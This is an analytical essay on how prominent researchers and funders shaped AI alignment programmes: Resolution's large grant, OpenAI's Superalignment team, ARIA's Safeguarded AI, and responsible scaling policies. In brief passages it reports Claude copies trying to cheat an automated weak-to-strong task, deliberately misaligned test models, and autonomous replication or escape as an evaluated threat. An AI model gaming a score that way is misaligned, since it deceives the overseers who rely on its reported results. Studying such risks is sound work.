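Resolution reports that Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after first speaking with the founders. The grant provides $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and the need for computing power. Coefficient was the only initial funder. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). The full $160 million is about 11 times what the same funder gave MIRI in general support from 2016 to 2020.

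*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives Coefficient Giving's brief published rationale for the grant. It presents the grant as an example of betting big from the start "where we have high conviction", and describes Resolution as a new organisation, led by Irving, that is scaling up rigorous alignment research. It names no one else at Resolution and doesn't explain where the conviction came from.

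| | MIRI, 2016 | MIRI, 2017 | Resolution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $0.5 million for one year | $3.75 million over three years | $108 million, plus $52 million conditional |
| Published evidence about the research | Detailed summary of reviews by four advisers and eight outside experts | One very favourable review by an unnamed researcher | None beyond a description of the work as rigorous |
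| Published doubts | Relevance, progress, manner and distance from academia | Advisers still sceptical on balance | None |

Open Philanthropy had written about MIRI at unusual length because it expected other donors to want a frank assessment. Coefficient's staff may have examined Resolution's plans just as closely in private. They already knew part of the team, since the funder had given Timaeus $1.56 million in about 2025. The published record doesn't show whether they consulted outside referees, so an outsider can't tell whether the decision about Resolution was well informed or rested on trust in Irving.

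Coefficient was also making all its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman's fame is directly relevant to the institute's purpose because other mathematicians are more likely to listen to him, but it is weaker evidence about which safety problems they should work on.

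### Criticism of Resolution

The most detailed public criticism comes from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. Ngo writes that Resolution offered him a job in agent foundations, then withdrew the offer because his public political opinions might make it harder to hire other people. He had published controversial posts and told the founders about a political reading course that covered topics such as racial differences in IQ. By his account, Irving hoped to recruit academics new to alignment and worried that such posts would put them off, though Ngo did not get the impression that any particular recruit had complained. Irving told him that equivalent left-wing posts would have led to the same decision.

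This is one side's account, from someone with an obvious grievance. One reader of his post thought any employer would reasonably worry about how staff and supporters would see him. But another, who accepted that some recruits might stay away, thought an organisation doing original research should tolerate this.

The reasoning Ngo attributes to Irving is close to Open Philanthropy's complaint about MIRI ten years earlier. In both cases, someone expected academics to avoid alignment research because of the people associated with it, and acted on that expectation without publishing any measure of the effect. Resolution seems to have inherited both the problem and the ambition to attract academics.

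Ngo raised two objections that don't depend on his own case. He worries that Resolution could become the main centre for principled alignment research while discouraging unusual ideas. He also fears that software for automating alignment research would be just as good at making AI more capable.

The founders acknowledge other risks in their launch post. Experienced researchers are scarce, and Resolution may hire people whom smaller groups need. It does not plan to train people who still need substantial mentoring, so its growth may do little for unknown researchers. The founders also expect one large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones, so they plan to speak up for smaller groups with funders, and a small part of the grant is meant to be passed on to others.

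The new organisation has also hired senior staff from a government body, although Berger argued in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that philanthropy could build expertise that regulators might later hire. Berger also said that government AI institutes had found it hard to keep their people.

### What else had changed since 2016

Much more money was available by 2026. The full Resolution grant would have used up 95% of the $168 million that Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, but it was no more than 16% of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. The funder could hardly have made the same grant two years earlier, whatever it thought of Irving.

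The funding of the Alignment Research Center, a theory organisation that Christiano founded, provides a rough check on the effect of reputation. Christiano co-invented debate, was a leading author on RLHF and, by 2022, was probably at least as well known in alignment as Irving. Open Philanthropy gave the centre two general grants, of $265,000 and, in November 2022, $1.25 million. The centre was small and may not have asked for more. Even so, the organisation of a famous theorist with a record much like Irving's received about a hundredth of Resolution's total, at a time when there was less money and less urgency.

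AI systems had also become useful for theory. Resolution's founders point to rapid improvement in programming agents since late 2025 and to new mathematics produced by AI, including a disproof of Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A theory group can now spend large sums on computing power, while MIRI in 2016 needed money mainly for salaries. The founders also think theory is well suited to automation because a proof helps separate real from apparent progress. They admit that AI systems are still much worse than the best researchers at choosing which theorems to prove.

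Urgency is a more complicated explanation. Coefficient's head of AI safety grantmaking expects that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and wants organisations to grow before then. But the 2016 advisers thought MIRI's theory would be least useful in a situation much like this. A short deadline favours Resolution's theory only if AI can speed it up enough, or if its ideas apply to neural networks from the start. Debate and singular learning theory meet the second condition much better than logical induction did. Open Philanthropy had also complained that MIRI had little practical experience of machine learning, which Irving clearly has.

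The programme's breadth is another advantage. Resolution lists five broad areas, from scalable oversight to game theory, and plans to give the director of each research division substantial freedom. If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. But these projects all rely on automation, so their chances are not independent. Suppose automation has a 50% chance of working well enough. If it does, each project has an independent 20% chance of success, and otherwise they all fail. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 34%. Putting the projects in separate organisations would reduce their dependence on one leadership and one funder, but they would still share the risk that automation fails.

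The portfolio even includes agent foundations. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces work on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, and recommends *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 introduction by two MIRI researchers, for the motivation behind this work. The post's author thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and considers slowing the race a higher priority. The advisers' doubts from 2016 therefore persist within the team. Agent foundations was once hard to fund at $1.5 million a year, and is now part of a much larger programme under leaders with better academic and industrial credentials.

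Those credentials may continue to affect the funding, because the remaining $52 million depends partly on hiring. Theorists who join after carefully examining the research give Coefficient new evidence about the quality of the work, but if they join because of Irving's name and the size of the first payment, Coefficient will be responding to a reputation it helped create. Coefficient could ask new staff, and people who turned down offers, which results they had read before deciding. It could also have outside mathematicians review those results without knowing who produced them.

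## Case history: Superalignment and Safeguarded AI

Resolution is too new to know whether its support will last, but two earlier programmes with prominent leaders have a longer record. OpenAI's Superalignment team started in July 2023 under two of the company's best-known researchers and closed within a year. Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that brought in one of the world's most famous computer scientists, has kept its budget but given up much of its original plan.

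### Superalignment's launch

OpenAI used the word "superalignment" for the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team with the goal of solving the core technical problems in four years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment and a co-author of the main RLHF papers.

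The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align stronger systems. Before trusting this automated researcher, the team would search its behaviour and internal computations for problems. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their checks detected the misalignment.

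The plan depended on computing power, and OpenAI promised 20% of what it had secured to date, spread over four years. The announcement also invited successful machine-learning researchers to join, even if they had never worked on alignment. But most of the company's existing alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), so Sutskever's fame can't explain why all of the early staff joined.

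OpenAI also launched a $10 million grant programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. Applicants needed no experience in alignment and would get an answer within four weeks of the deadline. The first research topic listed was weak-to-strong generalisation, the subject of the Superalignment team's best-known experiment. A prominent team could therefore spread its agenda by funding other researchers to work on it, as well as by publishing.

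### Weak teachers and strong students

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise AI systems that know far more than they do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced the human supervisor with a weak AI model. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained a separate copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor.

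They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with a perfect teacher − teacher's score)

Suppose the small teacher scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% after training on correct answers. If the large model instead scores 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

A student that copied its teacher exactly would recover none of the performance gap (a PGR of zero). But a student from the GPT-4 family, trained on labels from a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. This is probably because the student had already learned most of what the tasks required, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. The PGR rose to nearly 80% when the training also reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, including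 those that contradicted the teacher.

The method did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the step RLHF depends on. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

Even the good results may overstate how well the method would work on future models. The large model had learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, but nobody has written down superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. A future model may also be very good at imitating human mistakes, while the large model in this experiment had little practice at imitating a small model's mistakes.

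### The promised computing power

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and stopped working at the company. He formally resigned in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports a similar account from six people familiar with the team. They said the team's allocation never came close to 20%, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget meetings.

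One of these people said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth. The promise referred to the computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, a fixed annual allocation equal to 5% of it in the first year would be about 0.6% in the fourth.

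A later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. A share that small would fit only the plan that left most of the computing power until the fourth year, but the team closed in its first year.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and said that safety work had to keep improving. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development more than theoretical approaches to future ones. This could be a sincere disagreement about which research was more useful, but that would not excuse a broken promise.

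Five senators then asked, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would, NDTV reported. Kwon wrote that the 20% had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team.

OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that many teams would contribute, which partly supports Kwon. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described safety work on products such as ChatGPT as additional. Under Kwon's wording, OpenAI could count both kinds of work toward the promise. The promise drew enough attention that senators asked about it, but it was too vague for them to check the answer.

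Kahn's sources also said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to get it computing power. Five said the shortage worsened after he stopped working there, and one said it had existed from the start, which could both be true. The sources were anonymous, and some may have been defending their own team. OpenAI's products may also have needed more chips during those months.

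If the five are right, the case is unusually good evidence that reputation and power are different. Sutskever was at least as famous outside OpenAI after November 2023 as before, but he had lost his influence inside it, and the team suffered.

### Where the people and the ideas went

Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Leike joined Anthropic, as did Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another author of the weak-to-strong paper. OpenAI moved the rest of the team into its wider research division. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new arrangement would give safety enough priority.

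Weak-to-strong research continued without the team. Others could easily take it up because OpenAI had released its code and a pair of cheap models could replace GPT-2 and GPT-4. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) provided mathematical limits on the student's performance, which depend partly on the teacher's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches that accuracy. According to the paper, a student can also pick up its teacher's mistakes if training goes on too long.

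At Anthropic, Leike and Kirchner helped automate the research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on raising the PGR for two small, freely available models. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

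This was a limited version of the automated alignment researcher OpenAI had announced in 2023. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says its researchers chose the problem because it has a single, objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The best method also worked on mathematics problems (0.94), but less well on programming (0.47). It brought no clear improvement when researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full training system. Some copies tried to cheat, for example by ignoring the teacher and choosing the most common answer to each mathematics problem.

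In a later study, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce failures such as deception and flattery. Leike thus continued his research programme at a new employer, as Geoffrey Irving did. But outsiders had also taken up weak-to-strong research, and the part of Superalignment that needed the least computing power spread most easily.

### A proof before deployment

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds ambitious research. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with a proposal by David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. ARIA made him the programme's director. He had some reputation in alignment but was far less well known to the public than Sutskever.

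Developers usually test an AI system on a sample of situations. If 3,000 random trials produce no accident, they can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only in situations like those they tried. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wanted a guarantee that would cover every situation within a stated range, including those nobody had tested. It would have three components:

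- A world model is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the AI system will act.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable and how unlikely they must be.
- A verifier checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in that world model.

A thermostat gives a simple example. Suppose that in the world model, a room warms by at most 1°C a minute when the heater is on, and never warms when it is off. The specification requires that the room never exceed 30°C. The controller turns the heater on only below 25°C, and the room starts at 20°C.

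The proof has two cases. If the room is below 25°C, it will be below 26°C a minute later. If it is between 25 and 26°C, the heater is off and the room can't get warmer. So it never passes 26°C. The verifier has to check only two short steps, even though the room's temperature could follow infinitely many paths.

The proof is reliable only if the world model is accurate. If the model leaves out strong sunlight that can heat the room while the heater is off, the verifier will still approve the proof, and the room may overheat. Dalrymple therefore wanted AI systems to draft the models and specifications and search for proofs, and people to inspect the models and specifications. This arrangement was the "gatekeeper", and an AI system would go into use only after passing it.

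Many researchers thought the idea was impossible or impractical for real systems. Dalrymple divided the programme into three parts, each meant to answer an objection.

| Part | Objection | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can define safety in the real world mathematically | Software that experts on, for example, power grids can use to write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | AI that meets such a definition would perform too poorly to compete | A trained controller with proven safety limits that outperforms ordinary ones |
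| Applications | No organisation would use it | A working system in an industry where safety matters |

Dalrymple's larger, political ambition was for rival AI developers to agree to use their most powerful systems only with such safeguards. He hoped they would agree if the method worked quickly enough and made enough money along the way.

### Bengio and the funded teams

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report on AI safety, became scientific director of Safeguarded AI in August 2024. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) introduced him as a pioneer of deep learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He was to advise on the whole programme, particularly on machine learning and applications.

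ARIA had launched the programme months before Bengio's appointment, so the appointment can't explain its decision to start, though it may have brought attention and applicants. Bengio brought relevant expertise as well as his reputation, since he was working on similar methods and had written a paper about them with Dalrymple and others. Because of that shared work, his support was not an independent judgement of Dalrymple's idea.

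ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million. It funded 22 teams to work on the mathematical theory behind the programme's tools. Most were at universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh and Pisa, but two were led by independent researchers, and one worked on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic approach to AI safety. Small and unusual agendas could evidently win public money. Another nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*.

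### What ARIA cancelled

In November 2025, ARIA ended its search for an organisation to run the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI, shortly before applications closed. The chosen non-profit would have received £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget. ARIA had already offered up to five teams funding to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, the evaluation group, showed the same trend. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for.

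Dalrymple had told colleagues that ARIA would probably end up choosing nobody. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved. People who had championed the plan changed it themselves, as happened when Google DeepMind retreated from sparse autoencoders. Weak applications could also have made Dalrymple doubt that anyone would win. But the deadline had not passed, and METR's measurements independently support his explanation.

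ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. In 2026 it also cancelled the next round of applications in areas such as energy and transport, and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that must pass through it, and anyone who downloads a powerful model can run it without one.

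Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In May 2026 Ammann published a new version of *Safeguarded AI*, which said that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead help society withstand attacks and accidents by using AI to write software with proofs that it is secure. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting Android devices.

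A change of leadership may have made cybersecurity more attractive to ARIA. Kathleen Fisher, who became its chief executive after the first cancellation, had led an American military research programme on software with mathematically proven security. ARIA doesn't give her background as a reason. The programme was also good technical evidence for the new direction, because its software had withstood sustained attacks by testers, including when it was running on a helicopter.

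### Fame and control of resources

Prominent leaders helped both programmes at the start, but it is hard to say by how much. Superalignment got worldwide attention, a wealthy partner for its grants and a very large promise of computing power. OpenAI might have promised less, or nothing, to a team without its chief scientist. Safeguarded AI had its director and its first calls for proposals before Bengio joined, so his reputation probably raised its visibility more than its budget.

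Later, control of resources mattered more. Superalignment's leaders had to ask other executives for chips, and a public promise gave them no way to insist. At ARIA, Dalrymple was much less famous than Bengio, but he ran the programme and could redirect £18 million after a few conversations with senior managers. Bengio was an adviser, and ARIA cancelled or redirected both parts of the programme he had joined to focus on.

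Technical results seem to have had little to do with Superalignment's end. The weak-to-strong experiment was only a partial success, but neither Leike nor Kahn's sources said that OpenAI withheld chips because of disappointing research. The main reason ARIA gave for changing its plans was progress in AI, which made specialised training seem unnecessary but made the programme's tools more useful, because AI could now help write the proofs.

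Safeguarded AI's budget stayed at £59 million between 2024 and 2026, but the programme moved from controlling powerful AI systems towards using them to secure other software. Judging it by its budget alone would therefore overstate the success of its original agenda. Superalignment had almost the reverse outcome, since it lost its team and its promised computing power while others continued its research.

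These two cases can't show how often programmes with famous leaders fail, because both were chosen partly because of what went wrong. Suppose that 5 of 20 programmes with famous leaders collapse, as do 40 of 80 programmes without them. Programmes with famous leaders would then collapse half as often, at 25% instead of 50%, but anyone looking for failures among them would still find five. To estimate the real rates, researchers would have to list programmes at launch, before anyone knows which will last.

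## Official documents: what governments and company safety policies took up

Governments can take up a research idea through funding programmes, or by writing it into a law, a code of practice or an agreement with companies. Capability evaluation has gone further in this second way than any other alignment agenda. In early 2023, a small non-profit team was working out how to use such evaluations. By the end of 2025, the largest AI developers were expected under both a European code and a California law to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and check their models against them.

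### From model tests to a company policy

The team was ARC Evals, part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate with Christiano, led the team, which became the independent organisation METR in December 2023. ARC Evals had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of a model to acquire resources, copy itself to other computers and adapt to obstacles.

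Test results are of little use unless someone has decided how to respond to them. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, recalls in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that METR worked out a way to do this in early 2023, with advice from Christiano and others. Under what METR called a responsible scaling policy, a company would state in advance which dangerous capabilities it could not yet handle safely. If tests found one of them, the company would have to add specified safeguards or stop building more capable models until it could.

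Anthropic adopted the first of these company safety policies on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) defined a series of safety levels, modelled loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs, and placed the company's models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to autonomous replication. Anthropic would then need security that criminals were unlikely to defeat, and could release the model only if thorough expert testing found no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also promised to pause if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

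Anthropic wrote that it had designed the policy "in the spirit of" the framework by Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR), and its announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the idea. METR later made the same claim for itself. The claim is more credible because Anthropic, the better-known organisation, gave METR the credit. Anthropic also cited emerging proposals from the British, European and American governments.

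Much of the persuasion behind responsible scaling evidently took place in private, so publication dates give a misleading picture of METR's role. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later post by someone who helped develop the idea, describes working with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch" it. Yet METR's own *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, when it could already cite a speech by Britain's technology secretary and a press release from a California state senator that discussed responsible scaling.

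### Britain's version

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, needed outside experts. When its chair arrived in June 2023, the department responsible for it employed only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Christiano and Yoshua Bengio had joined its advisory board and that it would partner with ARC Evals.

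The UK technology secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park. On 27 October 2023 the government released its own guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The first of its nine practices was "responsible capability scaling", under which companies would set risk thresholds, commit to safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic had already adopted the idea and could now cite the government's recommendation. It said in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was "heartened" by the government's support.

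The guide's structure closely resembles METR's, but "threshold" is an ordinary word in risk management, so its appearance in both documents is weak evidence of borrowing. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" is much more distinctive, and it appears in both the British guide and a statement that 27 nations and the European Union agreed in Seoul in May 2024. Officials are unlikely to have invented the same phrase independently.

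British officials also made changes, asking companies to tell the government when a model reached a threshold and to reassess the remaining risk after adding safeguards. They suggested reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard from British safety regulation. The officials presented the guide as a collection of promising ideas from companies, academics and civil society, and did not require anyone to follow it.

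The idea's backing from a non-profit, a company, a funder and a government was less independent than it looked. Christiano had a part in at least four documents within about two months: the taskforce's report, Anthropic's policy, METR's post and the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). For the last, he was one of eight reviewers, who only provided comments. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, whom METR thanked for help with framing, spent months encouraging companies to adopt policies like Anthropic's. He disclosed in *We're not ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

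Even so, reputation may not explain why the taskforce chose ARC Evals. The group had already tested unreleased models at two leading companies, and a government that wanted to do the same quickly had few other groups to ask.

### Seoul, Brussels and Sacramento

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks published by December 2025 with the EU code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). SB 53 is binding, while the EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table shows how the central commitment changed from one text to the next.

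| Text | What triggers a response | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Specific signs of dangerous capabilities | Pause until protection improves |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Capabilities that define the next safety level | Pause training or delay release until safeguards are ready |
| British guide, 2023 | Risk thresholds set in advance | Prepare to pause development or release |
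| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risks the company has defined as "intolerable" | In the extreme, neither develop nor release the model |
| EU code, 2025 | Measurable risk tiers based on capabilities | Keep risks at an acceptable level |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | The company's own thresholds for catastrophic risk | Publish a framework and comply with it |

All six texts connect capabilities or risks to safeguards, but they are less consistent about committing companies to stop. All signatories to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, AGORA's copy) promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their own thresholds. Yet METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine of the 12 frameworks, and for halting development in eight. SB 53 requires companies to explain their thresholds but doesn't set any or order companies to stop training.

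METR had also wanted to prevent companies from changing their policies in a "rushed or opaque way", and SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The resemblance suggests influence, but many regulations have similar rules. The senator's 2023 press release is better evidence, because it shows that the idea of responsible scaling had reached the California legislature two years before the law passed.

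Regulators have also influenced METR. METR advises companies on their frameworks, and its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample document that follows the headings of the EU code. A company that uses the sample may be copying METR, the EU or both.

METR's original speciality, autonomous replication and adaptation, has become less prominent. Of the 12 frameworks METR compared, only Magic's lists it by name as a main threat. More of them cover AI that automates AI research, which Painter says he came to consider the more important turning point. Deference to METR's reputation could explain this change, because METR's own view had changed. But Painter also says that companies rarely ask why they should test for automated research, since they can see for themselves that an AI system able to improve itself would be hard to predict.

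Some companies also apparently found it easier to sign the Seoul commitments alongside famous companies than to write a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework, including all three Chinese ones. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

### The word "responsible"

Some alignment researchers supported the commitments but disliked the name. In the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the name implied companies could scale up AI responsibly and should normally keep doing so. He preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments" because readers would then know what to look for. The other participant agreed that the name was misleading but thought this mattered less.

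Habryka also feared that the policy, helped by its name, would win Anthropic the support of safety leaders before the company had made the most important commitments. Anthropic had not yet settled its safeguards for level 4, which the other participant described as the level at which a model might escape and copy itself. Habryka feared that critics would have less influence by the time anyone could tell whether Anthropic had made those commitments. He estimated that most people working on AI safety already had jobs at the companies concerned.

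People familiar with risk management in other industries made a separate criticism. *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* called the policies a "nice attempt" but proposed starting from established methods. Later official texts moved partly in that direction. The British guide refers to risk thresholds, and the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds by estimated risk as well as by capability.

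METR replied by changing its claims. Its original post, preserved in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. A month later, METR edited the post to say that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and that it did not intend them to replace regulation, explaining that readers had worried the post would suggest the opposite. Christiano made a similar point in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*.

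METR kept the name in that post but later switched to "frontier AI safety policy". Painter presents this as a neutral term for documents that companies name differently, not as a concession to critics. OpenAI has a "Preparedness Framework", Google DeepMind has a "Frontier Safety Framework", and SB 53 refers to a "frontier AI framework". The idea kept spreading after most organisations had dropped or avoided the word "responsible". The name may have helped in the first few months, when the British government adopted a version of it, but the policies did not depend on the name.

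"Safety" has been more durable because it covers so much. In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Wang compares a 2022 White House document, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, about mass casualties and large financial losses. A system could be safe under one and unsafe under the other. Wang argues that a loose word lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition, much as Rip and Voß say of umbrella terms.

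### Signatures, a chair and an appointment

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in October and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts.

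These speeches are unusually direct evidence that reputation affected what politicians said. The statement was a single sentence with no argument or data, so its authority came almost entirely from the people who had signed it. Their signatures may have made extinction a more respectable subject for a prime minister's speech, but they can't explain why Britain set up its taskforce, which it had announced in April, a month before the statement. They also can't explain why the taskforce chose to test models, because the statement did not recommend capability evaluation or any other research.

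Countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to an international review of the science, and Britain commissioned it with Bengio as chair. When the government announced the interim report, it described him as a "Turing Award-winning AI academic" and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. A well-known chair from outside the AI companies could make the review easier for rival governments to accept. But many people contributed to the report, and an international panel oversaw the work. The report could give officials evidence in favor of testing, but it made no policy recommendations, such as requiring tests.

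Bengio influenced the EU code more directly, by helping to write its section on technical safeguards as chair of the drafting group. The appointment doesn't show whether the European Commission chose him for his reputation, his expertise or both.

Governments that used Bengio's name and expertise took up only some of his proposals. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no major government imposed one. In 2024 he welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". His reputation was the same in each case, so something about the proposals must explain much of why governments took up some and not others.

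Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. His job included designing tests of advanced models, for which he was clearly qualified. His reputation also counted against him with some staff at the institute's parent agency, who objected to his expected appointment because of his links to effective altruism, according to anonymous sources cited by VentureBeat.

Christiano's appointment came too late to explain why the United States took up capability evaluation. President Biden had ordered work on testing for dangerous capabilities in October 2023, and the institute's parent agency was already responsible for it. Christiano may have affected which tests the institute ran and how well it ran them. To find out, researchers would need the institute's internal plans from before and after he arrived.

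### Interpretability and a company leader

Dario Amodei helped bring mechanistic interpretability into American policy documents. Soon after his April 2025 essay, the Federation of American Scientists recommended in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* that the federal government make interpretability a strategic research priority, set up research agreements between agencies and companies, and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI.

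The proposal cites Amodei's essay six times, borrows his comparison with an MRI scan and says that he "recently endorsed the importance and urgency of interpretability". His reputation seems to have helped turn one of his opinions into an industry projection. Amodei had said he would bet on reaching his goal within five to ten years. The proposal cites this as what "AI companies project", although the prediction came from one chief executive who was appealing for more investment. The proposal mentions the objections of Hendrycks and Hiscott in a single sentence.

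The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 included much of what the federation had proposed. It recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with the National Science Foundation and the renamed US AI institute as partners. The federation's proposal had named the same three bodies. The plan also recommended giving these subjects priority in the next national research plan.

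That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because these are the obvious bodies for such work and the government had already been interested for years. The federation's proposal notes that the 2019 national research plan and a 2021 national security commission had recommended more spending on interpretability, and DARPA had run a programme on explainable AI from 2017. Amodei probably made an old priority seem more urgent and gave it a memorable comparison. The published plan doesn't show whether its drafters had read his essay or the proposal.

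METR gave companies and officials a procedure they could put into a document. Interpretability had a company leader's backing but no comparable test that a regulator could require, so its supporters asked for research money. The federation acknowledged in its proposal that ranking companies by their interpretability work would be difficult at present and might be premature.

### New names for the institutes

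The British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the government announced a new team to study criminal misuse. Societal impacts had been one of the three risk areas in the British government's 2023 discussion paper, alongside misuse and autonomous systems.

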